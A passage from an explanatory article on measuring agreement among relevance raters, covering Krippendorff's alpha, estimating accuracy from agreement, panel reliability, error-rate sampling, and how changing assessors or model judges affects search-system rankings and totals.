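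For the ten-document example, that range runs from about −0.06 to 1, so we can learn almost nothing from ten documents about how well A and B agree. With 100 documents in the same proportions, it would be about 0.42 to 0.75, and with 1,000, about 0.53 to 0.63. Intervals in real studies are often wide too. Seefried and colleagues compared the raters' consensus with the combined grades of several language models and found a weighted kappa of 0.31 on 295 items, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.42. On the 24 items from company policies, it was 0.24, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.51.

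If the labels come from a few queries, drawing single documents makes the confidence interval for agreement too narrow, because one misread query can affect all its documents. It is better to draw whole queries. Klie and colleagues found that only about half of the papers with human annotators in their survey measured agreement, and that the samples were often too small for firm conclusions.

The overall value can hide one weak rater or one badly worded category, so Klie and colleagues also recommend calculating agreement for each pair of raters and each label. In Arda and colleagues' results, AC1 was 0.96 for whether a dataset was still being updated but −0.09 for its publisher, because annotators variously took "publisher" to mean the website that hosts the data, the venue that published the paper or the authors' institution. A clearer definition would improve those labels more than extra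 votes would. AC1 was also high, up to 0.93, for some rarely documented facts, because annotators agreed that the information was missing. Those scores don't show whether annotators would agree when a paper does include the information.

Project staff can calculate alpha for each query in a search collection in the same way, to find ambiguous queries such as "dog day afternoon meaning". Values for single queries will be noisy, and queries with few relevant documents will have low alpha even if the raters understood them well. Staff should read the disputed documents before they rewrite a query or blame a rater.

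If a project publishes every rater's original labels, as Klie and colleagues advise, readers can recalculate agreement with another coefficient or distance function.

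## What agreement shows about accuracy

Alpha measures how consistently raters label documents, but people often read it as a measure of how often the labels are right. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) found a coding manual for dialogue research that said kappa served to "assess labelling accuracy". Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability, replicability and accuracy. Labels are stable if a rater repeats them, replicable if different raters with the same instructions produce them, and accurate if they match a trusted standard. Agreement between raters is evidence of replicability, which Krippendorff considers weaker than evidence of accuracy. Projects rely on agreement because they rarely have a trusted standard.

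### Calculating accuracy from agreement

Under some strong assumptions, agreement does reveal accuracy. Suppose that every document is either relevant or not, that two raters are each right with probability $p$ on both kinds of document, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is $A=p^2+(1-p)^2$, which rearranges to

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

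Raters A and B agreed on eight of their ten documents. With $A=0.8$, the square root $\sqrt{2A-1}$ is 0.775 and $p$ is 0.887, so each rater would be right about 89 percent of the time.

| Agreement between two raters | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 72% | 82% | 89% | 95% | 97% |

Two raters who were each right only 11 percent of the time would agree on 80 percent of documents too, so the calculation also assumes that raters do better than chance.

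Three raters need not be equally accurate. If raters 1 and 2 err independently, $2A_{12}-1$ equals $(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$, as the section on weighting explained. Three pairs of raters give three such equations, and solving them for the first rater gives

$$p_1=\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}\right).$$

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of documents, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent, the square root is $\sqrt{0.48\times0.32/0.24}=0.8$, which makes rater 1 90 percent accurate. The same formula gives 80 percent for rater 2 and 70 percent for rater 3.

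Shared errors distort these estimates, as they distort rater weights, even when they change agreement only slightly. If raters 2 and 3 agreed on 70 percent of documents instead of 62, the formula would give accuracies of 81, 89 and 76 percent, and rater 2 would look like the best. With only 100 documents, chance could cause that change.

Even without these assumptions, agreement on a yes-or-no label sets an upper limit on accuracy, as long as each document has a right answer. When two raters disagree, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 of 100 documents, at least 20 of their 200 labels are wrong, so their average accuracy is at most 90 percent. In general, the limit is $(1+A)/2$, where $A$ is the fraction of documents on which they agree. High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, because both raters could be wrong on all 80 documents on which they agree, which would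 make their average accuracy 10 percent.

### When the assumptions fail

The most important condition is that the raters make their errors independently. Suppose that 40 of 100 documents contain the query's words, and 25 of these are relevant. Another five documents are relevant but use different words. Two raters who mark only the keyword matches as relevant will agree on all 100 documents, with an alpha of 1, and the formula will give their accuracy as 100 percent. Their actual accuracy is 80 percent, because they accepted 15 irrelevant documents and missed five relevant ones.

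Errors can also coincide less often than chance would predict, but this has little effect on the estimate. If two raters are each right 90 percent of the time and never make a mistake on the same document, they agree on 80 percent of documents, and the formula gives an accuracy of 89 percent. The estimate is also close to the raters' average accuracy when one is much better than the other. A perfect rater and one who is right 80 percent of the time average 90 percent, and the formula again gives 89, though it doesn't show which rater is perfect.

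Assuming that raters are equally accurate on relevant and non-relevant documents causes more problems when few documents are relevant. The table compares two pairs of raters who make independent errors on a collection where 5 percent of documents are relevant.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents each rater recognises | 90% | 50% |
| Non-relevant documents each rater rejects | 90% | 98% |
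| Agreement | 82% | 94% |
| Accuracy calculated from agreement | 90% | 97% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 96% |
| Share of "relevant" labels that are wrong | 68% | 43% |
| Alpha | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The calculated accuracy is nearly right for both pairs, but it doesn't show that raters in the second pair miss half of the relevant documents. Alpha doesn't distinguish the pairs either. It is about 0.25 for both, although the first pair accepts too many documents and the second overlooks too many, and a project would need a different remedy for each problem.

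As the previous section showed, the first pair's alpha would be 0.64 if half the documents were relevant, although the raters would be no more accurate. Ratings that hardly vary can lower alpha in the same way. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports an alpha of −0.15 for the clarity of voice assistants' speech, although an AI model's ratings were within one point of the average of three human raters in 90.9 percent of sessions. The low alpha does not show that the ratings are bad, but the 90.9 percent is only weak evidence of accuracy. If nearly all sessions deserve a high rating, a judge who gave every session the same high rating would also come close to the average.

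In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) conclude from a study of word meanings that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality set of labels.

Agreement would be better evidence of accuracy if raters' mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), which analyses repeated answers from language models, proves that over many votes, an answer with more than half of the total must be right if no wrong answer gets more than half of the wrong votes. A yes-or-no label has only one wrong answer, so every mistake lands on it and even unanimity does not guarantee a correct label. A four-grade scale has three wrong answers per document, but this helps less than it seems to because raters who misjudge a document usually choose the next grade up or down.

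### The reliability of a panel

Alpha measures how well one rater's label predicts another's. If several raters vote on each document, the reference label is usually more reliable than any single vote, so alpha understates its quality. In the example with 5 percent prevalence, raters who are 90 percent accurate have an alpha of only 0.25. A majority of seven such raters is right 99.7 percent of the time, and only about 5 percent of its "relevant" labels are wrong.

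Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, recommend measuring the reliability of the combined label directly. They have two separate panels of $k$ raters label the same items, combine the ratings within each panel, and calculate alpha between the two sets of combined labels. To test this, they collected new ratings twice for WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs rated for similarity from 1 to 10, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings and 0.940 between averages of 13.

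Repeating the whole job is expensive, but projects that average their ratings can use the Spearman-Brown formula from 1910. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a value for the item and an independent random error. The reliability $r$ of one rating is the variance of the item values, $V$, divided by the total variance, $V+E$. Averaging $k$ ratings divides the error variance by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

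$$R_k=\frac{V}{V+E/k}=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

With a single-rater reliability of $r=0.574$ and $k=13$ raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.946, close to the 0.940 that Wong and Paritosh measured. Estimating $r$ for the formula takes only two ratings per item.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, report both figures for relevance grades. They paid 46 people with degrees in the relevant subjects to grade 2,268 documents from 0 to 4, without showing them which search system had found each document. At least three people graded each one. Alpha for one person's grade was 0.571, below both of Krippendorff's usual cut-offs, but the reliability of the average grade was 0.802. The formula predicts 0.80 for three raters. To reach 0.9, the project would need about seven raters per document, from

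$$k=\frac{R_k(1-r)}{r(1-R_k)}=\frac{0.9\times0.429}{0.571\times0.1}=6.8.$$

The formula works for averages, not for majority votes, and Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient that does the same for votes. It can overestimate or underestimate the reliability of a majority vote. If half the documents are relevant and raters are right 70 percent of the time, alpha is 0.16. The formula predicts 0.36 for three raters, but majority votes from two panels of three would have an alpha of 0.32. For raters who are 90 percent accurate at 5 percent prevalence, it predicts 0.70 for seven raters, while majority votes of seven would have an alpha of 0.95. A majority vote ignores the difference between 7–0 and 6–1, but an average includes it as error. A project with six votes per document can measure the reliability of a three-person majority by splitting the votes at random into two panels of three.

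Wong and Paritosh advise projects to report the reliability of a single rater as well as that of the panel, because single-rater reliability describes the labelling process, while panel reliability describes the labels people will use. Panel reliability can be high even when the instructions are vague, because the average of enough raters is stable.

The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI systems' responses on mental health, and the pooled reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.269. The experts disagreed most about the responses with the highest stakes, and the paper concludes that they followed different clinical frameworks. Alpha for how well the responses kept boundaries was negative (confidence interval −0.244 to −0.160). Adding more experts of the same mix would make the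 average more stable, but it might be a judgment that no clinician would make.

### Why a reliable panel can still be wrong

In the Spearman-Brown formula, an item's value is what raters of this kind would say on average, not the truth. A mistake they all make is part of that value, so it increases both $V$ and the reliability. The earlier example of misleading documents shows how far reliability and accuracy can differ. Raters were right 80 percent of the time on nine documents in ten and 20 percent of the time on the tenth. Suppose that half the documents are relevant, including half of the misleading ones.

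| Raters in each panel | Alpha between two panels' majority labels | Accuracy calculated from agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 80% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 90% | 82% |
| 7 | 0.87 | 97% | 87% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 100% | 90% |

Two very large panels would give identical labels and both be wrong on the same tenth of the documents. A panel's reliability therefore shows only whether another panel recruited in the same way would produce the same labels.

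### Cut-offs and verbal labels

Krippendorff advises rejecting data with an alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, accepting data at 0.8 or above, according to *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the text-analysis software maker ATLAS.ti. Stricter limits apply if someone's life may depend on the result. Social scientists often draw tentative conclusions from data between the two values, according to *Sklar's Omega* (2018). An alpha of 0.8 means that raters disagree one fifth as often as chance would predict. The ATLAS.ti guide incorrectly says it means that 80 percent of the data is coded better than chance.

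*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic study of texts and media. Researchers in that field often look for correlations between hand-coded variables, and Krippendorff wrote that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) urged language researchers to adopt kappa and implicitly assumed that the rule applied to kappa too. The threshold therefore comes from the use of labels to find correlations, and nobody derived it from how accurate labels must be to test a search engine.

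The accuracy raters need to reach a given agreement threshold varies widely between collections. The next table shows how accurate each of two raters must be to reach the thresholds, assuming independent errors and equal accuracy on relevant and non-relevant documents.

| Share of documents truly relevant | Accuracy needed for alpha of 0.667 | Accuracy needed for alpha of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.8% | 94.7% |
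| 31% | 91.8% | 95.4% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Few relevance raters are 98.9 percent accurate, so a project that applied the 0.8 rule to a random sample of a web collection would reject almost everyone's labels, including labels that could be very accurate once combined by majority vote.

The usual words for levels of kappa come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. Values up to 0.2 are slight agreement, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and above that almost perfect. Other scales use other words for the same numbers. The experts' reliability of 0.269 for mental health responses is fair on Landis and Koch's scale but poor on the one the study used, and Krippendorff would reject the data. The words are especially unhelpful at the borders. Seefried and colleagues called the same agreement both strong and moderate, and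 their Fleiss' kappa was 0.40, on the border between fair and moderate.

Klie and colleagues found many misuses of these scales in their survey of dataset papers. Landis and Koch's ranges are for Cohen's kappa on yes-or-no labels, but papers applied them to Fleiss' kappa and to tasks with more than two labels. Some described values below 0.3 as reasonable. About half the papers that reported agreement did not interpret it, and alpha rarely exceeded 0.8. James reports that Wong and colleagues proposed replacing fixed cut-offs with a benchmark from repeating the task with new raters. This benchmark shows what agreement is achievable, but it would be low for a task that everyone performs badly.

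A single alpha can also depend heavily on who did the labelling. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had five annotators look for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated, in 1,482 tweets. The annotators chose among three labels and used the same guidelines throughout. Three of the five labelled each of seven batches of about 185 tweets.

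| Annotators | Alpha in each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.753, 0.693 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.544, 0.381, 0.324 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.280, 0.218 |

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the variation mainly to the team and not to the tweets. Another batch, which all five annotators labelled, supports this: annotators 1, 2 and 3 agreed well with each other, while annotators 4 and 5 agreed less with the rest. But agreement within the same team of three ranged from 0.324 to 0.544, so the tweets or chance also mattered. A project that had hired only the first team would have passed the 0.667 cut-off, while a project with the last team would have concluded that the task was not feasible. These results don't show which team understood enthymemes better, because annotators 1, 2 and 3 may share a way of reading political tweets.

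### Random and systematic disagreement

Reidsma and Carletta argue that the pattern of disagreement matters more than its amount. They tested this in a simulation of 3,000 items, each with one correct label out of five possible labels. They altered the labels to imitate human mistakes, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They then trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. Because they knew the correct labels, they could compare the network's accuracy measured against the faulty labels with its true accuracy.

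When the simulated raters made random mistakes, the network did not learn them. Even when kappa was very low, the network was more accurate than its score showed, because some of its correct answers were counted as wrong. When the raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score became too high. If the items' features were very strongly linked to the correct labels, the score was too high only when kappa was below about 0.55. If the link was weak, the score could be too high even when kappa was above 0.8.

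The simulation covers one simple feature and two kinds of mistake, so its exact values don't carry over to relevance labels, but the mechanism does. A relevance filter trained on labels from generous raters will also be generous, and this will raise its score when it is tested against the same raters' labels.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern. This test can't work on yes-or-no labels, because two raters who disagree always give opposite answers. For those labels, a project can count how often each rater said yes when they disagreed. If two raters disagree on 30 documents and one of them accepts 28, that rater is more generous. If each accepts about 15, there is no sign of such a bias, though they may still differ on particular queries. Neither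 test can detect a bias that both raters share, because a shared bias doesn't make them disagree.

Pastor and Oostdijk's experiments suggest that disagreement can also carry useful information. They trained one model on majority labels and another on probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method, which preserve some of the annotators' uncertainty. On 149 new tweets containing 51 enthymemes, the majority-label model found 31 of the enthymemes and the probability model found 36. Pastor and Oostdijk call the result preliminary because the gain was small and the two models had different training objectives.

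### Measuring accuracy directly

To measure accuracy, a project has to compare labels with something other than the raters' own votes. It can mix in documents with known labels, which can also be used to weight raters. Schmidt and colleagues placed an obviously off-topic document in some of their lists and discarded the whole review if the rater graded that document above 0. This catches people who aren't paying attention, but someone who passes may still misjudge difficult documents.

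A project can also show raters the same document twice. If a rater gives different yes-or-no labels to 10 percent of the repeated documents, at least 5 percent of the rater's labels on the repeated documents must be wrong, because one label in each contradictory pair is wrong. The error rate could be higher, since a rater who misreads a query will make the same mistake both times. TREC's assessors could have repeated mistakes in this way on near-duplicate documents.

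Later events sometimes show whether a label was right. If a lawyer marked an email as irrelevant and it later proved decisive in the court case, the label was wrong. For most searches, no such event happens. A searcher stopping after reading a document is weaker evidence that the document was relevant, because people also stop when they give up.

The most generally useful check is for an expert to label a random sample without seeing the raters' labels. The sample must include documents on which the raters agreed, because re-reading only the split items would miss errors the raters share. Braylan and colleagues describe a common practice of first measuring agreement to see whether the task is clear, then sampling the agreed labels to check that they match what the project wanted. Only 18 percent of the papers with human annotators in Klie and colleagues' survey reported an error rate. Most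 of these checked only a sample, with a median of 200 items, and none gave a statistical reason for the sample size.

### The margin of error for 200 documents

Suppose that an expert reads 200 documents at random and finds that 12 labels, or 6 percent, are wrong. The usual approximation for the 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{200}}=0.033,$$

so the error rate in the whole collection is probably between about 3 and 9 percent. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise against this approximation because it performs badly when errors are rare. They recommend an exact interval, which contains every error rate that would not make the observed result very unlikely.

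| Wrong labels among 200 | Simple approximation | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 12 | 2.7% to 9.3% | 3.1% to 10.2% |
| 40 | 14.5% to 25.5% | 14.7% to 26.2% |

If a sample contains no errors, the normal approximation implies that the whole collection is certainly free of errors, and if it contains two, the range of likely error rates extends below zero. A sample of 200 can distinguish a collection with 2 percent errors from one with 20 percent, but it cannot distinguish 5 percent from 8 percent. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole collection if it is smaller. If the true error rate is 5 percent, a sample of 456 gives a margin of about 2 percentage points.

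These margins apply when errors on different documents are independent. A rater who misreads a query may mislabel many of its documents, so the margin is wider for 200 documents from five queries than for 200 from a hundred. If the sample has $m$ documents per query and errors on the same query have correlation $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With $\rho=0.1$, the 3.3-point margin becomes 7.3 points for 40 documents from each of five queries, and 3.5 points for two from each of a hundred.

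The margin also covers only random sampling error, not differences in how checkers judge labels. Klie and colleagues cite TACRED, a set of sentences with labels for how two people or things are related. Its makers checked 300 labels and estimated that 6.7 percent were wrong. Another team later inspected the whole set and found 23.9 percent. Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples, but 20 errors in 300 give an interval of only about 4 to 10 percent, so chance alone can't explain the gap. The two teams probably judged the labels differently, or the first sample was not representative. A third team estimated about 50 percent from a non-random sample of suspicious items, which is a reason not to estimate an error rate from such items.

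### Rare relevant documents and fallible experts

When relevant documents are rare, a random sample gives little information about how many the raters missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents with 50 relevant, the majority of three raters labelled about 75 documents relevant, of which about 49 were. An expert with time for 200 documents could read all 75 and a random 125 of the other 925. The expert would learn exactly how many of the "relevant" labels were wrong, but would probably find no missed documents among the 125, since the raters had missed only one or two in the whole collection. Finding none is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2.9 percent, or 27 missed documents among the 925. The expert could therefore conclude only that the raters had found at least 64 percent of the relevant documents, although they had found about 97 percent.

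The expert's own mistakes also distort the estimate. Suppose that 5 percent of the reference labels are wrong and that an expert, independently, is wrong on 5 percent of documents. The expert will differ from the reference on

$$0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.05=9.5$$

percent of documents, nearly twice the true error rate. If the expert's error rate $e$ is known, the project can recover the true rate from the observed difference $d$ as $(d-e)/(1-2e)$. When the expert shares errors with the raters, the difference may be too small instead, and the project can't correct for this without a better standard.

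When a project only needs to decide whether a batch of labels is good enough, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling. The project chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then calculates how many labels to inspect and how many mistakes to allow. For instance, an expert can read 98 labels from a large batch and accept the batch if no more than four are wrong. A batch with 2 percent errors will pass about 95 percent of the time, and one with 8 percent errors about 10 percent of the time. This can halve the number of labels the expert would need to read to estimate the error rate. It doesn't produce an accuracy figure to publish, so it suits checks during labelling better than a final report.

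## How much the choice of labels changes the results

Even a careful project produces only one of several defensible sets of labels. Another expert might have settled documents 3 and 9 differently, and another five raters might have preferred the idiom to the film. People who use the labels need to know whether their conclusions would hold with a different set. The direct test is to repeat the analysis with another defensible set.

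### Search rankings under new assessors

Ellen Voorhees of NIST ran the classic test in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). She used two TREC collections in which one assessor had labelled the pool of documents for each query. Two more assessors then labelled a sample of each pool as relevant or not relevant, giving three sets of labels per query. In the older collection, the sample held up to 200 documents that the first assessor had judged relevant and 200 judged not relevant. Choosing one of the three sets separately for each query gives $3^m$ possible combinations for $m$ queries, and Voorhees ranked the search systems under a sample of them.

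The assessors often disagreed about which documents were relevant. Researchers measure agreement with overlap, the number of documents that both assessors accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. Raters A and B in the ten-document example have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. In Voorhees's study the overlap was 0.36, according to Parry and colleagues, who repeated the test in 2025. At that level, a second assessor accepts about 53 percent of the documents the first accepts.

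Yet the order of the systems barely changed. Kendall's tau between rankings from different label sets was 0.89, which means that about 43 of the 780 pairs in a list of 40 systems swap order. Two earlier studies, from 1968 and 1992, had found overlaps of 0.30 and 0.49 and similarly stable rankings. These results are a major reason TREC usually pays one assessor per query.

Parry and colleagues doubted that the result still held, because newer collections have short passages, four relevance grades and queries with no description of what the searcher needs, and because many newer systems learn from relevance labels. They took the 43 queries of a 2019 TREC passage collection and assigned each to two new annotators from a pool of eight retrieval researchers. Each researcher labelled about 1,125 query-passage pairs. The annotators relabelled every passage that the official assessor had graded 1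 or higher and a sample of those graded 0, without seeing the official grades.

| Judges compared | Overlap on four grades | Overlap on two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Official assessor and two new annotators | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.48 |
| The two new annotators only | 0.42 to 0.63 | 0.71 to 0.89 |

The study's headline figure of 0.15, the average of the first range, is far below Voorhees's 0.36, but it counts only exact matches on a four-grade scale. On a two-grade scale, the overlap was slightly higher than Voorhees's. The 0.15 may also reflect a copying error, because the four-grade overlap is identical to Cohen's kappa in all four groups of annotators.

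The new annotators agreed with each other much more than with the official assessor. Part of the gap comes from how the passages were chosen. The sample contained every passage the official assessor had accepted, including any accepted by mistake or out of generosity, and a second reader can only lower the grades of those. Grades mostly fell, from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Of 800 passages the official assessor had graded 0, the annotators raised 13 percent, most of them to 1.

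The ranking of systems was again stable. Its tau with the official ranking was 0.879 using only the new annotators' labels, and 0.897 using Voorhees's method, which mixes in the official labels. The official labels supply about a third of each mixed set, so the second figure slightly overstates the agreement. Both figures are just below the usual threshold of 0.9, so even a second group of competent people would narrowly miss it. The systems' scores also fell under the new labels, so scores from different sets of labels can't be compared, even when the order of the systems is the same.

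### The rankers that moved

Some systems changed rank much more than average. Parry and colleagues drew 10,000 mixed label sets and counted how often each pair of systems swapped places. A language-model ranker and another neural ranker often swapped, even when their scores were far apart. Systems that match words, such as BM25, mostly kept their places. The runs that moved most used a large language model or a smaller model trained to copy one.

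Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on the same collection have fitted some systems to the official assessor's opinions. The evidence is mixed. Runs that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reorder BM25's results fell significantly in the system rankings under the new labels, but GPT-4o runs that started from a stronger first ranking were more stable. GPT-4o presumably had the same exposure to the original labels in both cases, and Parry and colleagues attribute the difference to its sensitivity to the order of the passages it is given. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to resist that sensitivity, often rose in the rankings.

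They also evaluated the new annotators as if they were a search engine, sorting each query's passages by the annotators' grades and scoring this ranking against the official labels. Each passage had two new grades, which they combined in three ways.

| Rule for combining the two grades | nDCG of the top ten | Share of the top ten that is relevant | Relevant passages found in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
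| Minimum | 0.76 | 0.67 | 75% |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.71 | 86% |
| Maximum | 0.79 | 0.70 | 86% |

If one annotator gives a passage 1 and the other gives it 2, the minimum is 1, the maximum is 2 and the mean is 1.5. Only the mean places this passage between those that got two 1s and those that got two 2s. The minimum performs worst, because one strict or inattentive annotator can give a good passage a low label. The differences between the rules are about as large as the margins of error on each score (0.05 to 0.07), so the ranking of the rules is only suggestive. The comparison measures how well each rule predicts one official assessor's labels, and a project that wanted labels acceptable to most searchers might prefer a different rule.

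The best search systems score 0.78 to 0.80 on this collection, just below the annotators' 0.81. Parry and colleagues treat 0.81 as a practical ceiling, and suggest that a system scoring above it would be fitting the official assessor's opinions rather than getting better at search. The ceiling could be higher, because the mean of five or ten annotators would probably predict the official grades better than the mean of two. It could also be lower, because the annotators ranked only a selected set of passages that included everything the official assessor had accepted, which made their task easier and inflated the share of relevant passages they found.

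### Label changes that average out and label changes that don't

Rankings of search systems are stable because they depend on differences between systems, averaged over many queries. If a new assessor is stricter with every passage, all systems lose points together and the differences change little. If the new assessor reads some queries differently, a system may gain on one query and lose on the next. Suppose changing the assessor shifts the gap between two systems on each query by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over $n$ queries, the standard deviation of the shift in the average gap is $0.15/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.023 for 43 queries and 0.0075 for 400.

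A bias that favours one system does not shrink with more queries. If the labels add 0.02 to the weaker system's score on every query, they still add 0.02 to its average over 400 queries. The table shows the chance that a set of labels will rank the weaker system first.

| True lead of the better system | 43 queries, no bias | 400 queries, no bias | 43 queries, bias of 0.02 | 400 queries, bias of 0.02 |
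|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 9% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.03 | 9% | Under 0.1% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.08 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

More queries make the measured order of the systems more likely to be correct when there is no bias, but in the top row, where the bias is larger than the true lead, they make the wrong order almost certain. The bottom row shows why older studies found stable rankings. When systems differ a great deal, neither noise nor a small bias can reverse their order.

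*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of bias towards one system. A re-ranker is a model that scores the passages a search engine has found and reorders them. Meng and colleagues used eight re-rankers from three model families as judges, either by taking their true-or-false answers or by counting every passage above a certain score as relevant. They compared the resulting labels with NIST's on five years of TREC data. Agreement on single passages was low to moderate, with kappas of about 0.23 to 0.48. But ranking the systems submitted to TREC by these labels gave much the same order as using NIST's, with a tau mostly between 0.8 and 0.93 on a measure of the whole ranking.

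Meng and colleagues then had each judge rank nine systems: BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the eight re-rankers. Every judge favoured its own re-ranker and others of the same family. RankLLaMA-7B ranked itself first and the larger RankLLaMA model second, while the larger model ranked itself first and RankLLaMA-7B second. Two families that don't write out their reasoning before answering also favoured each other over Rank1, which does.

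When a re-ranker is evaluated with labels made from its own scores, its ranking looks perfect on every query. Averaging over queries can't correct for this. The re-ranker sorts passages by score and labels those above the cut-off as relevant, so all the passages labelled relevant come before all the others.

A high tau can hide a large error in the rank of a single run. The 2019 collection has 37 submitted runs, which make 666 pairs. If biased labels lift one run from tenth place to first and leave the rest in order, only nine pairs change, and tau is still 0.973. If that run is the new system the researchers want to test, they will wrongly conclude that it beats all the others. Checking the rank of each system under study is safer than relying on a high tau.

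NIST's labels can disadvantage a system too. On the 2019 data, 96 percent of the top ten passages from RankLLaMA-7B had a NIST label, but only 85 percent of those from Rank1-7B did. Passages without a label count as not relevant, so Rank1's score is probably too low because some of its unlabeled passages are relevant.

### A total that changed with the reader

Changing the labels can move two systems' scores up or down together, but a total has no second score to compare it with. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) estimates how much money private donors gave US universities for research between 2020 and 2024. Donors report each grant on a tax form with a short statement of purpose, such as "Cancer research" or "General support". The data cover 799,675 grants worth $126.4 billion, with 121,070 distinct purpose texts. Three people independently labelled a sample of 651 texts as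 research, not research or unclear, using the same written rules.

The three readers agreed on whether a text was research for 77 percent of the texts, which accounted for 91 percent of the money. That agreement is respectable, but reader 3 labeled 28 percent of the texts as research, while readers 1 and 2 labeled 21 and 19 percent. Koomullil estimated the total using each reader's labels and several ways of combining them.

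| Labels used | Share of texts called research | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 21% | $11.34 billion |
| Reader 2 | 19% | $10.10 billion |
| Reader 3 | 28% | $14.04 billion |
| Majority of the three | 22% | $11.59 billion |
| Research if all three agree | 11% | $7.30 billion |
| Research if any reader says so | 35% | $16.58 billion |
| After adjudication | 28% | $13.49 billion |

The totals from the three readers differ by up to $3.93 billion. The 95 percent interval for the adjudicated total runs from $12.8 to $14.2 billion and reflects only the uncertainty from sampling texts. The difference between readers is up to 2.7 times the width of that interval ($1.43 billion), and the totals for readers 1 and 2 and for the majority vote fall outside it. A larger sample would narrow the interval but not the gap between readers, because a lenient reader adds money to the total wherever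 a text is in doubt.

Koomullil also had a rule-based program and three language models label every text. The estimates based on these labels ranged from $12.5 to $15.0 billion. After Koomullil corrected each estimate against the same human-labeled sample, they agreed to within $0.4 billion. In this study, the choice of human checker affected the estimates much more than the choice of program or model.

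The readers met afterwards to adjudicate the 152 texts on which they had split. Their joint decision differed from the majority vote on 53 of them. Of the 84 texts that only one reader had called research, the group moved 46 to research. It moved only 7 texts the other way, and the changes together raised the total by $1.90 billion.

Where the readers disagreed, one may have noticed something that the other two overlooked. The group could see everyone's first labels when it settled these 152 texts, and its decisions matched reader 3's first labels on 109 of them, reader 1's on 85 and reader 2's on 57. Reader 3 may have been right most often or may have been the most persuasive, and the group recorded no reasons that would help tell which. It did not review the other 499 texts, so any mistake that all three readers had made stayed in the total. With those labels fixed, the total could have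 been anywhere from $7.30 billion to $16.58 billion, depending on how the group settled the disagreements.

The new labels also changed the result of a comparison between methods. Koomullil compared two ways of combining the machine labels, a model trained on the human labels and Dawid and Skene's estimate with its probabilities rescaled to fit the human sample. The measure was log loss, which penalises a method for giving a low probability to the correct label. The trained model was better by 0.021 against reader 1's labels, with an interval that excluded zero, but the difference was 0.000 against the adjudicated labels. All three language models disagreed with reader 1 on 59 texts, but with the adjudicated labels on only 25. On 47 of those 59, at least one of the other two readers had given the models' answer.

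Any project that reports a count, rate or total can repeat Koomullil's check if it has kept the original votes. The project calculates the result separately from each rater's votes and publishes the range of results beside the sampling interval.

### Scoring against one rater at a time

Koomullil's spread is also a reason to consider an alternative to merging votes. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue that a project should usually score a system against each rater's labels separately and then average the scores. In their view, when people legitimately differ about an item, the value of a system's answer is the share of people it pleases. A randomly chosen rater's label gives an unbiased estimate of that share, while a majority label overstates support for the more popular answer.

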